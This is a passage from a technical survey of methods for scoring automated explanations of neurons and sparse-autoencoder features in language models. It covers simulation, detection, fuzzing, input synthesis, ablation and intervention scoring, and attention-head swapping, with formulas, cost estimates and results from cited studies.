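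Checking an explanation against a known answer doesn't show how the explainer reached it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model as their own agent but no prescribed procedure. Claude Code identified the whole task as often as their agent, with an accuracy of 0.767. But it changed the network's activations to test its ideas in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it never loaded the network, because the example inputs and outputs were enough to guess the task.

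A model can score well on the benchmark and still explain another circuit badly. Gemini identified the most tasks on the compiled circuits, but seven of its ten explanations of the Llama circuit were wrong. Although one circuit with ten components is too little evidence to rank the models, Gemini's mistakes suggest a reason for the gap. Some components of the Llama circuit carry signals that correlate with the answer, but removing them barely changes the output because other components do the same work. Gemini often described these signals as causes. A circuit compiled from a short program probably has few redundant parts, so an explainer can do well on the benchmark without checking for redundancy.

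## Scoring explanations with a language model

A good explanation lets a reader who knows nothing else about a unit predict when the unit will be active. The reader can be a crowd worker or a language model. The model reads the explanation and some text, then predicts how the unit responds to the text. An evaluator compares these predictions with the recorded activations. Nobody has to label the text or supply a correct explanation, so the evaluator can repeat the test for every unit in a network.

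### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring in 2023. Going by the description that Atkinson and Feucht give, the procedure for one neuron in GPT-2 XL is:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts of text and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show the explainer, GPT-4, the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations, and have it write a short explanation.
3. Give the explanation to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which has not seen the activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token of the test excerpts.
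4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, over all tokens in all excerpts together.

The feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" could be tested on two phrases, "please don't stop singing" and "the bus stop closed". Counting each word as one token, the true activations might be 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0. A simulator with the correct explanation might predict 5 for the first "stop" and 0 for everything else. The correlation would be 1 even though the simulator predicted 5 instead of 8, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. A simulator with the explanation "the word *stop*" would predict 5 for "stop" in both phrases, for a correlation of 0.65. But if the evaluator had picked a second phrase without "stop", both explanations would have scored 1.

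The average score for neurons in layer 10 was only 0.147. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations fitted the simulated ones better, and repeated the process. The final directions averaged 0.718. GPT-4 could evidently simulate a unit well when a short description fitted it, so much of the low average was probably due to the neurons. The result doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses these directions, since the search selected them for their scores.

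The score also depends on the simulator. Larger simulators got higher scores from the same explanations, and in 2023 even GPT-4 simulated neurons less well than people did. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, that the simulator is weak, or that the neuron has no short description. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring explanation may do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

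### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation doesn't need to predict exactly how strongly a feature activates. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so someone who could tell only whether it was active, and guessed its average strength whenever it was, would capture most of the variation in its activation. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that separates activating passages from the rest. This makes scoring much simpler but loses some information, because a passage that barely activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature counts as much as one about the bridge itself.

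In *detection*, the scorer reads an explanation and five passages in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each passage. The prompt includes worked examples. In one, the explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The answer is 1 for passages about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and about players at tackle and guard, and 0 for passages about a defensive end and about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The answers for the defensive end and for the tackle and guard are hard to get from the explanation, since defensive end is also a football position, and neither a tackle nor a guard is a tight end. A scorer could easily get such passages wrong because the explanation is loosely worded.

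*Fuzzing* uses the same format, but some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. In the football example, marking "tight end" is correct, while marking "about" and "men" in a sentence about offensive line coaches is incorrect.

EleutherAI's 2024 version drew seven activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range. In five of every seven, it marked the activating tokens, giving 50 correct items. In the other two, it marked randomly chosen inactive tokens, about as many as an average passage has active ones, giving 20 incorrect items. Inspecting the results by hand, the researchers found that the scorer did badly on the incorrect items, which is surprising given that the marks were random. They suspected that the task was too hard for the model.

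### Balanced accuracy

A scorer that accepts nearly everything will still be right most of the time if most items are correct. *Balanced accuracy* avoids rewarding this by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of item:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating items judged correctly}}{\text{all activating items}} + \frac{\text{non-activating items judged correctly}}{\text{all non-activating items}}\right)$$

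*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that the pattern of marks in fuzzing can reveal the answers. It also reports that Neuronpedia, a website that hosts explanations of SAE features, stores fuzzing runs with 20 activating and 5 non-activating items. If a scorer judges 18 of the 20 activating items and 3 of the 5 non-activating items correctly, its success rates are 0.9 and 0.6, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. Its raw accuracy is 21 out of 25, or 84 percent. A scorer that always answered "yes" would get all 20 activating items right and all 5 of the others wrong. Its raw accuracy would be 80 percent, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as for guessing.

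A mistake on one of the 5 non-activating items lowers the final score by 0.1, compared with 0.025 for one of the 20 activating items. If the items are independent, the 0.75 in the example has a standard error of about 0.11, so it is barely distinguishable from 0.6 or 0.9. Paulo and colleagues used 100 items of each kind, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.03. Their median scores were 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection.

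### Surprisal and embedding

Paulo and colleagues also tried two tests in which the scorer doesn't answer questions at all. *Surprisal scoring* uses a base model, one that only predicts text and has had no training to follow instructions. If an explanation is good, reading it first should make activating passages easier to predict. For a passage $x$ and an explanation $z$, the evaluator computes

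$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the passage and $\tilde{z}$ is a fixed, uninformative description, "Various unrelated sentences." If $z$ mentions four-digit years, for example, the model should find "2012" less surprising, and $V$ should be higher for passages that contain a year. The score is the AUC, which measures how well $V$ separates activating passages from the others.

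*Embedding scoring* treats the explanation as a search query. A small model turns the explanation and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the explanation and again computes the AUC. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

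The tests often disagree. Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores, but only 0.44 with detection and 0.15 with surprisal. Embedding and surprisal scores agreed much better, at 0.79. The tests probably disagree because simulation and fuzzing depend on identifying the right tokens, while the others depend more on identifying the right kind of passage.

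Individual features show how this happens:

- One explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer accepted "is needed" when it carried marks but could not tell which unmarked passages would activate the feature, since almost any passage contains a verb like this.
- An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to notice that the marks were on a link. The simulator had to work out which parts of the link were active.
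- An explanation about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, but the sentence as a whole has little to do with logic.
- An explanation about words of direction and movement scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most activating passages did mention motion, but the simulator chose the wrong words in them.

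Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test when possible. For instance, a high fuzzing score with a low detection score is a fairly clear sign that an explanation names the right tokens but leaves out the context.

### Writing new inputs

*Input synthesis* reverses the procedure. A model writes new text from the explanation, and the evaluator runs the unit on that text. The unit should activate if the explanation is right. EleutherAI had a model write ten sentences for each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, and for a significant fraction of the explanations, the model failed to write sentences that activated the feature. Some of these explanations may have left out essential context, though a more capable model might also have had more success.

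Most versions compare the new text with something neutral. SASC, the explainer that summarizes the phrases a function responds to most, uses

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean activation on new text} - \text{mean activation on unrelated text}}{\text{standard deviation of the activation}}$$

so a score of 1 means that text written from the explanation raised the activation by one standard deviation. The image test in *LINE* uses nearly the same ratio. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a model write five activating and five neutral texts for each explanation. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), the prompt for neutral sentences asks for a completely unrelated topic and forbids any token that might activate the feature.

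MAIA's developers compared three explanations of each neuron, from MAIA, MILAN and a human researcher. From each explanation, GPT-4 wrote seven descriptions of images that should activate the neuron and seven of generic images. The developers pooled all 42 descriptions so that each explanation was also tested on images based on the other two. For each explanation, another copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven descriptions most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely, and the developers measured the neuron's average activation on the images for each set.

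Input synthesis is good at exposing explanations that are too broad. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in the model Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia's method explained as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE's agent wrote test sentences with "won't" and "don't", but the feature stayed inactive. It responds to "can't". Someone who looked only at existing activating text could have missed this, because every example would have contained such a contraction.

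Han and colleagues measured how reliably text written from an explanation activated the feature (generation) and how well the explanation predicted activations on held-out text (prediction). For features in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, Neuronpedia's explanations scored 0.52 on prediction but only 0.12 on generation, while their own scored 0.68 on prediction and 0.67 on generation. The comparison covers ten features per layer, and it somewhat favors their agent, which revises its explanations by writing test sentences and so practices the generation task. But the gap between Neuronpedia's two scores doesn't depend on the agent, and it shows that an explanation can be accurate enough to recognize activating text and still leave out details needed to write it.

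An explanation that is too narrow, such as "Labrador" for a neuron that responds to all dogs, still passes the test easily. The neutral texts don't expose the problem because they avoid anything related, so an evaluator also needs existing text to find the activations that the explanation misses.

### What machine scoring costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at the prices of the time:

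| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring would cost about $50.

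Simulation takes a lot of computation because it requires a prediction for every token. For 100 passages of 32 tokens each, simulation needs 3,200 predictions per feature, while detection needs 100 yes-or-no answers. The all-at-once version of simulation gets every prediction from a single pass, but the evaluator needs access to the probabilities that the simulator assigns to tokens in its own prompt. Providers of the best closed models did not offer these probabilities, so their customers had to use the token-by-token version. Llama and Claude gave similar fuzzing and detection scores, but Claude gave higher simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the cost of fuzzing on Llama with the cost of simulation on Claude.

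Fuzzing with Llama costs $0.007 per explanation. The 2026 version of the crowd study of image neurons paid about 320 times as much, $2.16 for each pair of a neuron and an explanation, which would come to $216,000 for 100,000 pairs. The crowd workers gave 540 ratings per pair, so they cost only about 60 times as much per judgment. They also judged photographs instead of text. Token-by-token simulation with Claude would have cost slightly more than the crowd, so the savings then came as much from asking simpler questions as from replacing people with a model.

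### How the choice of examples shapes the score

Explanations written only from a feature's strongest activations can score lower because they omit some of what the feature responds to. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "buffer". When the explainer was given only the top examples, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, it added zones and cushions, the word "buff", and Buffy, the television character. The narrow explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the broader one scored 0.95 and 0.93.

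The broader sample can also make an explanation worse. For another feature, the explanation written from the top examples was clearly about food, leftovers and eating, and it scored 0.89 on both tests. The one written from random examples was a vague statement about tokens near prepositions and articles. It scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than guessing.

Over more than 500 features, explanations written from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating passages, but their accuracy fell faster as activations got weaker, and they scored lower on average. This result depends on the test, which drew equally from every tenth of the activation range. Testing only the strongest activations would not have revealed the problem. EleutherAI makes the related point that explanations should be expected to score better when the explainer's and scorer's examples come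 from the same distribution. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much weak activations matter before comparing two explainers, because that choice may determine which one scores higher.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that chance also plays a large part in the scores of SAE features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how consistently the same features scored well. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is near 1 if each feature keeps its score and near 0 if the differences are mostly noise.

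| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Rewording an explanation hardly affected its simulation and detection scores, as one would hope, but it changed the fuzzing scores. Drawing new examples from the same text had a much larger effect. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as expected by chance.

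Some of the variation between sources is legitimate, since a feature that responds to computer code will look different on Wikipedia. Low values can also arise when most features are about equally easy to explain, because small errors can then reorder them. Even so, a single score is weak evidence that a particular feature has a good explanation. Averages over many features were steadier, with mean detection scores on Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. But van der Ben and colleagues found that the choices in the table together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, so small differences in averages between papers may not mean much either. They recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws and reporting how much the scores change.

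### Neuron descriptions in November 2026

These tests are still in use, with much stronger models running them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, then gave the descriptions to a judge model. They report three main results:

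- In detection, the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95 percent accuracy, compared with random text.
- In simulation, the predicted activations were good enough to repair 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that was repairable at all. This covers only the range where the neuron is strongly active.
- In input synthesis, the model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

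They also used a fourth test, mode classification. A *mode* is a group of firings in which the neuron has the same function in the network. Most of the neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

The descriptions seem much better than those from 2023, when most explanations scored poorly, although the 73 percent isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores because it is not a correlation. It is also hard to use a badly wrong description to write text that beats the maximum of such a large corpus.

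The detection score is less demanding. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a hundred, and the judge correctly classifies 95 percent of both activating and non-activating passages. Only about 16 percent of the passages it labels as activating will actually activate the neuron. Random text is also easy to reject. One of the neurons responds mostly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. A description that mentioned the whole American West would probably separate its activating passages from random text almost as well as the correct one, and a description that left out tornadoes would score only slightly lower.

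Tigges and colleagues have a reasonable argument for concentrating on strong activations. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations from the neurons in the model's expert layers, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. A description that ignores weak activations may therefore still cover most of what matters, which would make the failures Paulo and colleagues found at the low end of the range less worrying for these neurons. But 2.9 percent is an average, and the loss could rise much more on a few unusual kinds of text.

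testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the results depend heavily on which prompts and documents the researchers used. People want interpretability partly so that they can anticipate behavior in situations nobody has seen before, and success on ordinary text doesn't establish that. The reply suggests trying the same methods on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, on system prompts, and on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes a simple standard for any explanation, that it should help someone predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt would.

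## Testing explanations by intervening on the network

Simulation, detection, fuzzing and input synthesis all check whether an explanation predicts when a unit is active. None of them shows whether the network uses the information the unit carries. If the weights connecting a neuron to later layers were all zero, its explanation could still pass all four tests, even though deleting the neuron would not change the network's output.

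To find out whether a network uses a unit's information, researchers have to change the unit's activation and observe the output. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 to test OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They also checked how well the highest-scoring explanations predicted the neurons' activity.

### The highest-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues call the check on activity the *observational mode*. They applied it to 300 of the explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8, using generated sentences to measure precision and existing text to measure recall. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for a mean F1 of 0.56. That is low for explanations in the top 0.6 percent by OpenAI's own measure, but the explanations did contain information, since F1 was zero when they were paired with random neurons.

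Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). This was partly because the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, a range too narrow to show much correlation. Still, nobody could have used these scores to pick out the reliable explanations in the group.

Some of the wrong explanations were nearly right. One neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When Huang and colleagues rewrote their test sentences with opposites, so that a "negligible" impact became a "drastic" one, the neuron activated about as strongly as before. It seems to respond to descriptions of how big or small something is. They found at least six errors involving opposites when they inspected 100 explanations that had missed activating text. The "days of the week" neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the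 word "on", and it did not fire on days that did not follow "on". In most cases, though, the missed text formed a coherent concept unrelated to the explanation.

In the *intervention mode*, an explanation is a claim that the network's answers depend on the concept by way of the neuron. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a concept that explanations mention, such as locations, and a prompt whose correct continuation depends on it, such as "The capital of Canada is".
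2. Fill in the prompt with at least 30 different examples, and confirm that GPT-2 XL gets them all right.
3. Form 256 random pairs of these prompts. In each pair, one prompt is the *base* and the other is the *source*.
4. Run the model on the source and record the activations of the neurons being tested.
5. Run the model on the base, but set those neurons to the recorded values.
6. Count a success if the model now gives the source's answer.

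For a base $b$, a source $s$ and a neuron $a$, the condition for success is

$$\text{output}\big(b \text{ with } a \text{ set to } a(s)\big) = \text{output}(s)$$

For example, the base might be "The year after 2023 is" and the source "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now continue the base with 2001. If it still gives 2024, changing that neuron was not enough to change the year the model used.

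Huang and colleagues wrote two tasks for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, expressions of time, and plurals. These concepts cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27 percent of the total. Since a single neuron may do very little, they changed groups of neurons together, from 1 percent of a layer to the whole layer. They compared three ways of choosing the group: the neurons with the highest-scoring explanations that mention the concept, neurons picked at random, and the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test prompts.

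On most tasks, using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. The only exception was numbers, where the explanations did better than random choice but far worse than tracking the activations.

This result doesn't show that every explanation was wrong. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's answer, so even a perfect explanation of one neuron would have failed the test on its own. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80 percent of the effect, but that is still about 1,280 neurons. The stronger evidence against the explanations is that changing some groups of neurons did change the answer, and the explanations did not help to find those groups. The method that found them used only recorded activations, although it had the advantage of seeing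 the test prompts. The activations in this experiment therefore contained useful information about which neurons affected the answer, and the explanations failed to capture it.

### Putting simulated activations into the network

The intervention mode needs a suitable task for every concept. Bills and colleagues had already proposed a test that works on any text. In *ablation scoring*, the evaluator replaces a neuron's true activations with the ones that a simulator predicts from the explanation, and measures how much the network's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which requires three runs of the network on each text $x$:

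1. Run the network normally and record its probabilities for the next token at every position. Call these $m(x)$.
2. Run it again with the activations of neuron $n$ replaced by the simulated ones, $s(x)$, to get $m(x, n=s(x))$.
3. Run it a third time with the neuron fixed at its average activation, $\mu$, to get $m(x, n=\mu)$.

The evaluator compares the outputs using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD). For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$,

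$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over all possible next tokens and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The JSD is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The ablation score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x)),\; m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu),\; m(x)\big)\big]}$$

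where AvgJSD is the JSD averaged over positions in the text and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts. If fixing the neuron at its mean causes an average divergence of 0.010 and the simulated activations cause 0.004, the score is 0.6. Perfect simulation scores 1. An explanation that is no better than assuming the neuron never varies scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

Unlike correlation, this score gives more weight to mistakes that change the network's output more, and it penalizes predictions on the wrong scale. The score is unstable for neurons with little effect on the output, because both divergences are close to zero and their ratio is mostly noise.

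Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) applies ablation scoring to image-recognition networks, with SigLIP as the simulator, and reports scores more than three times those of earlier methods. In 2026, Goodfire reported a similar measure, in which simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the damage.

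A high ablation score doesn't mean the explanation describes what the neuron does to the output. The simulator only has to predict the neuron's activations, and the rest of the network computes the output from them. The explanation "periods" could score 1 for a neuron that is active on periods, whether the neuron signals a capital letter or counts sentences.

Replacing one neuron is also a lenient test, because the rest of the network is intact. EleutherAI tried to replace the encoder of a whole SAE, the part that computes the feature activations, with a language model that relied only on the explanations. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, this almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance.

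This happened because the simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, switched on far too many inactive features. The SAE has about 131,000 features, of which around 50 are active on a given token. Using the explanations, the simulator correctly identified 42 percent of the active features and about 90 percent of the inactive ones. This is a balanced accuracy of about 0.66, which would be a passable detection score. But 10 percent of the inactive features is about 13,000, so only about 21 of the roughly 13,000 features it switched on would really have been active. EleutherAI estimated that the simulator would have to classify at least 99.9 percent of the inactive features correctly. It also predicted the strength of active features poorly, with correlations of about 0.2 at best.

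EleutherAI got a better result when it used the SAE's own activations but kept only the strongest 20 percent of active features. The model's output was then roughly as close to normal as with all the active features. Explanations might therefore not need to cover every weak activation, but they would need to produce far fewer false positives.

### Explaining a unit by its effects

If an explanation is about what a unit makes the model write, it is more direct to amplify the unit and look at the text. Paulo and colleagues developed *intervention scoring* for this purpose. They give the model a prompt and let it continue twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer model then reads each continuation and computes how likely the explanation is, given the text. The score is

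$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the explanation, $i$ is text generated under the intervention, $g$ is text generated without it, and $p$ is the scorer's probability. If the explanation "reputation" has a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.02 after the amplified text, that prompt contributes $\log 20$, or about 3.0.

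In detail, the procedure for each feature is:

1. Collect 40 passages that activate the feature at different strengths, and cut each one off at the first token where the feature is active. Use 10 to write the explanation and 30 to score it.
2. For the 10, amplify the feature and list the next tokens whose probabilities rise most. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, sees these lists and summarizes what the feature promotes.
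3. For the 30, generate up to eight tokens with and without amplification.
4. Show each text to the scorer, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and record the probability that it gives to the explanation as the next words.

Researchers have to control the strength of the amplification, because a strong enough push on almost any feature will make the model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues tune each intervention until the average KL divergence between the model's normal and altered predictions is within about 10 percent of a set value. In their tests, features from an SAE with random weights and real features with their explanations shuffled both scored lower than real features with their own explanations, so the score depends on whether the explanation is right.

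In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with high fuzzing scores tended to have slightly lower intervention scores. The two methods graded different explanations of each feature. Fuzzing graded one that the explainer had written from activating text, and intervention scoring graded one that it had written from the feature's effects. The negative correlation therefore reflects differences between features and isn't evidence that fuzzing rewards bad explanations. Some features that are hard to describe by their inputs are easy to describe by their outputs, so a low fuzzing score doesn't show that a feature has no simple meaning. The "reputation" feature in this layer, for example, had a detection score of only 0.6. Early layers, where nearly all features had low intervention scores, showed little correlation between the two scores. Layer 41 also showed little correlation, for reasons that are less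 clear.

Paulo and colleagues call a feature an *output feature* if it causes some property of the output that is easy to explain in natural language. They think explanations of these effects may become more valuable as models improve. To say exactly when the "reputation" feature activates, an explainer would have to work out when the model predicts a word about reputation, which may be as hard as the model's own task. But it could remain easy to describe what happens when someone amplifies the feature.

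Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the same feature has a clear input and a clear effect. They used the logit lens on each feature's direction to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. A feature's *input score* is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list. Its *output score* is roughly the probability the model gives to the most probable token on the list when they amplify the feature after a neutral prompt. They computed both scores for 100 random features in each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and most features in the middle layers scored low on both.

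Two of their examples show the difference:

- A feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When they amplified it strongly after "She saw a", the model mostly repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".
- A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens were forms of "hair". With moderate amplification, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

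An explanation that fails an output test may still correctly describe what the feature records. For example, "the word *primary*" describes the "primary" feature well, and the feature's effect makes sense once a reader knows this. But a scorer looking at a page of "school school school" might well reject the description.

### How well ordinary explanations predict outputs

Most published explanations are based on text that activates a feature, so it is unclear how well they describe the feature's effects on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested this by amplifying a feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They used three prompts at four strengths, which gave 12 short texts, and did the same for two other features chosen at random. They then gave a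 judge model the description and asked it to pick which of the three sets of texts came from the described feature. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B (the main channel through which the model's layers pass information), the judge succeeded 49 percent of the time with descriptions based on activating text, 57 percent with those based only on tokens from the logit lens, and 55 percent with those based on the tokens whose scores changed most under amplification. Descriptions based on both inputs and outputs did best, at about 66 percent. On tests of activity, the single methods ranked in the reverse order, but the combined descriptions again usually did best.

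One feature is active mainly on text about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and covered complementary aspects for 23. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for the remaining 13 there was no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both kinds of test, so agreement across all features is probably lower. This may partly explain why Arad and colleagues found so little overlap, though they also used a stricter comparison of individual tokens.

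Knowing a feature's effects can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never activated in Neuronpedia's data and wrote prompts based on the tokens these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features in the residual stream but only 9 percent of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of the beginning-of-text marker followed by one such token.

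The judge's task is fairly easy because the wrong answers come from random features. The explanation "conflict" would probably be enough to pick out the texts about war if the other sets were about cooking and computer code. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the test fairly noisy, so they used thousands of features. The test is better suited to comparing methods than to certifying a single explanation.

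Better explainer models have improved scores on input tests more than on output tests. *SAEExplainer* uses both of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests to compare Neuronpedia's default explanations, written by GPT-4o mini, with explanations written by GPT-5. Across two layers in each of three models, GPT-5's explanations raised the success rate by an average of 13 percentage points on the input test but only 3 on the output test. In one layer of Gemma 2 27B, the default explanations scored 33 percent on the output test, which is no better than guessing. Both explainer models were given the same kind of evidence, text that activates the feature, and this may contain too little information about the feature's effects.

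*SAEExplainer*'s own system had the best output score in five of the six layers, including 71 percent in a layer of Gemma 2 9B where GPT-5's explanations scored 63. But in a separate test at five depths of that model, its output score fell steadily in the last layers while its input score stayed above 80 percent. This is surprising because Paulo and colleagues and Arad and colleagues both found that features in later layers have clearer effects. The cause may be the system's training, which rewarded explanations for producing text that activates the feature but did not directly reward them for describing the feature's effects.

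Someone who wants to steer a model can also skip the explanation and choose SAE features by their measured effects. Arad and colleagues tried this on a steering benchmark for Gemma 2 9B that combines ratings of whether the concept appears, how fluent the text is and whether it follows the instruction. In layer 20, the average score was 0.29 for all features and 0.55 for those with an output score of at least 0.1. In layer 31, the same filter raised the average only from 0.39 to 0.47. Output scores are good at ruling out features that won't work, but discarding features also leaves fewer concepts to steer toward. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than steering with the filtered features, scoring about 1.07 in both layers.

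### Swapping attention heads

All these interventions act on one number per token, which doesn't suit attention heads. Haklay and colleagues propose a *supervision-free evaluation*, which needs neither human judgments nor reference explanations. They use it to evaluate how their agent and one-pass system grouped the heads of published circuits. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model. A good grouping should therefore put interchangeable heads together and keep other heads apart.

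An attention head has two sets of weights. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what information it passes on from them. For every pair of heads in a circuit, Haklay and colleagues exchange the KQ weights, run the model on 40 examples of the task, and compare its next-token probabilities with the original ones. They then do the same with the OV weights. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

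$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right)$$

where each JSD is the divergence that the exchange causes. The square root of a JSD is called the Jensen–Shannon distance.

They checked this on head 10.0 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit. It was closer to the other name movers than to heads with different published roles.

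The *silhouette score* turns these distances into a grade for a grouping. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its own group, and let $b$ be its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette is

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If a head has an average distance of 0.2 to the rest of its group and 0.5 to the nearest other group, its silhouette is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6. Moving it into that other group would swap the two distances and change its silhouette to (0.2 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.6. The grade for the whole grouping is the average silhouette of all its heads, which can range from −1 to 1.

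Haklay and colleagues graded groupings from five of their six tasks. The sixth, about years, is missing, presumably because its published analysis puts all the heads in a single group, and a silhouette needs at least two. Each cell for a system gives its average over repeated runs, followed by its best run:

| Task | Random | Expert | Agent: mean / best | One-pass: mean / best | Rank correlation with expert agreement |
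|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.12 | −0.08 / 0.21 | 0.74 |
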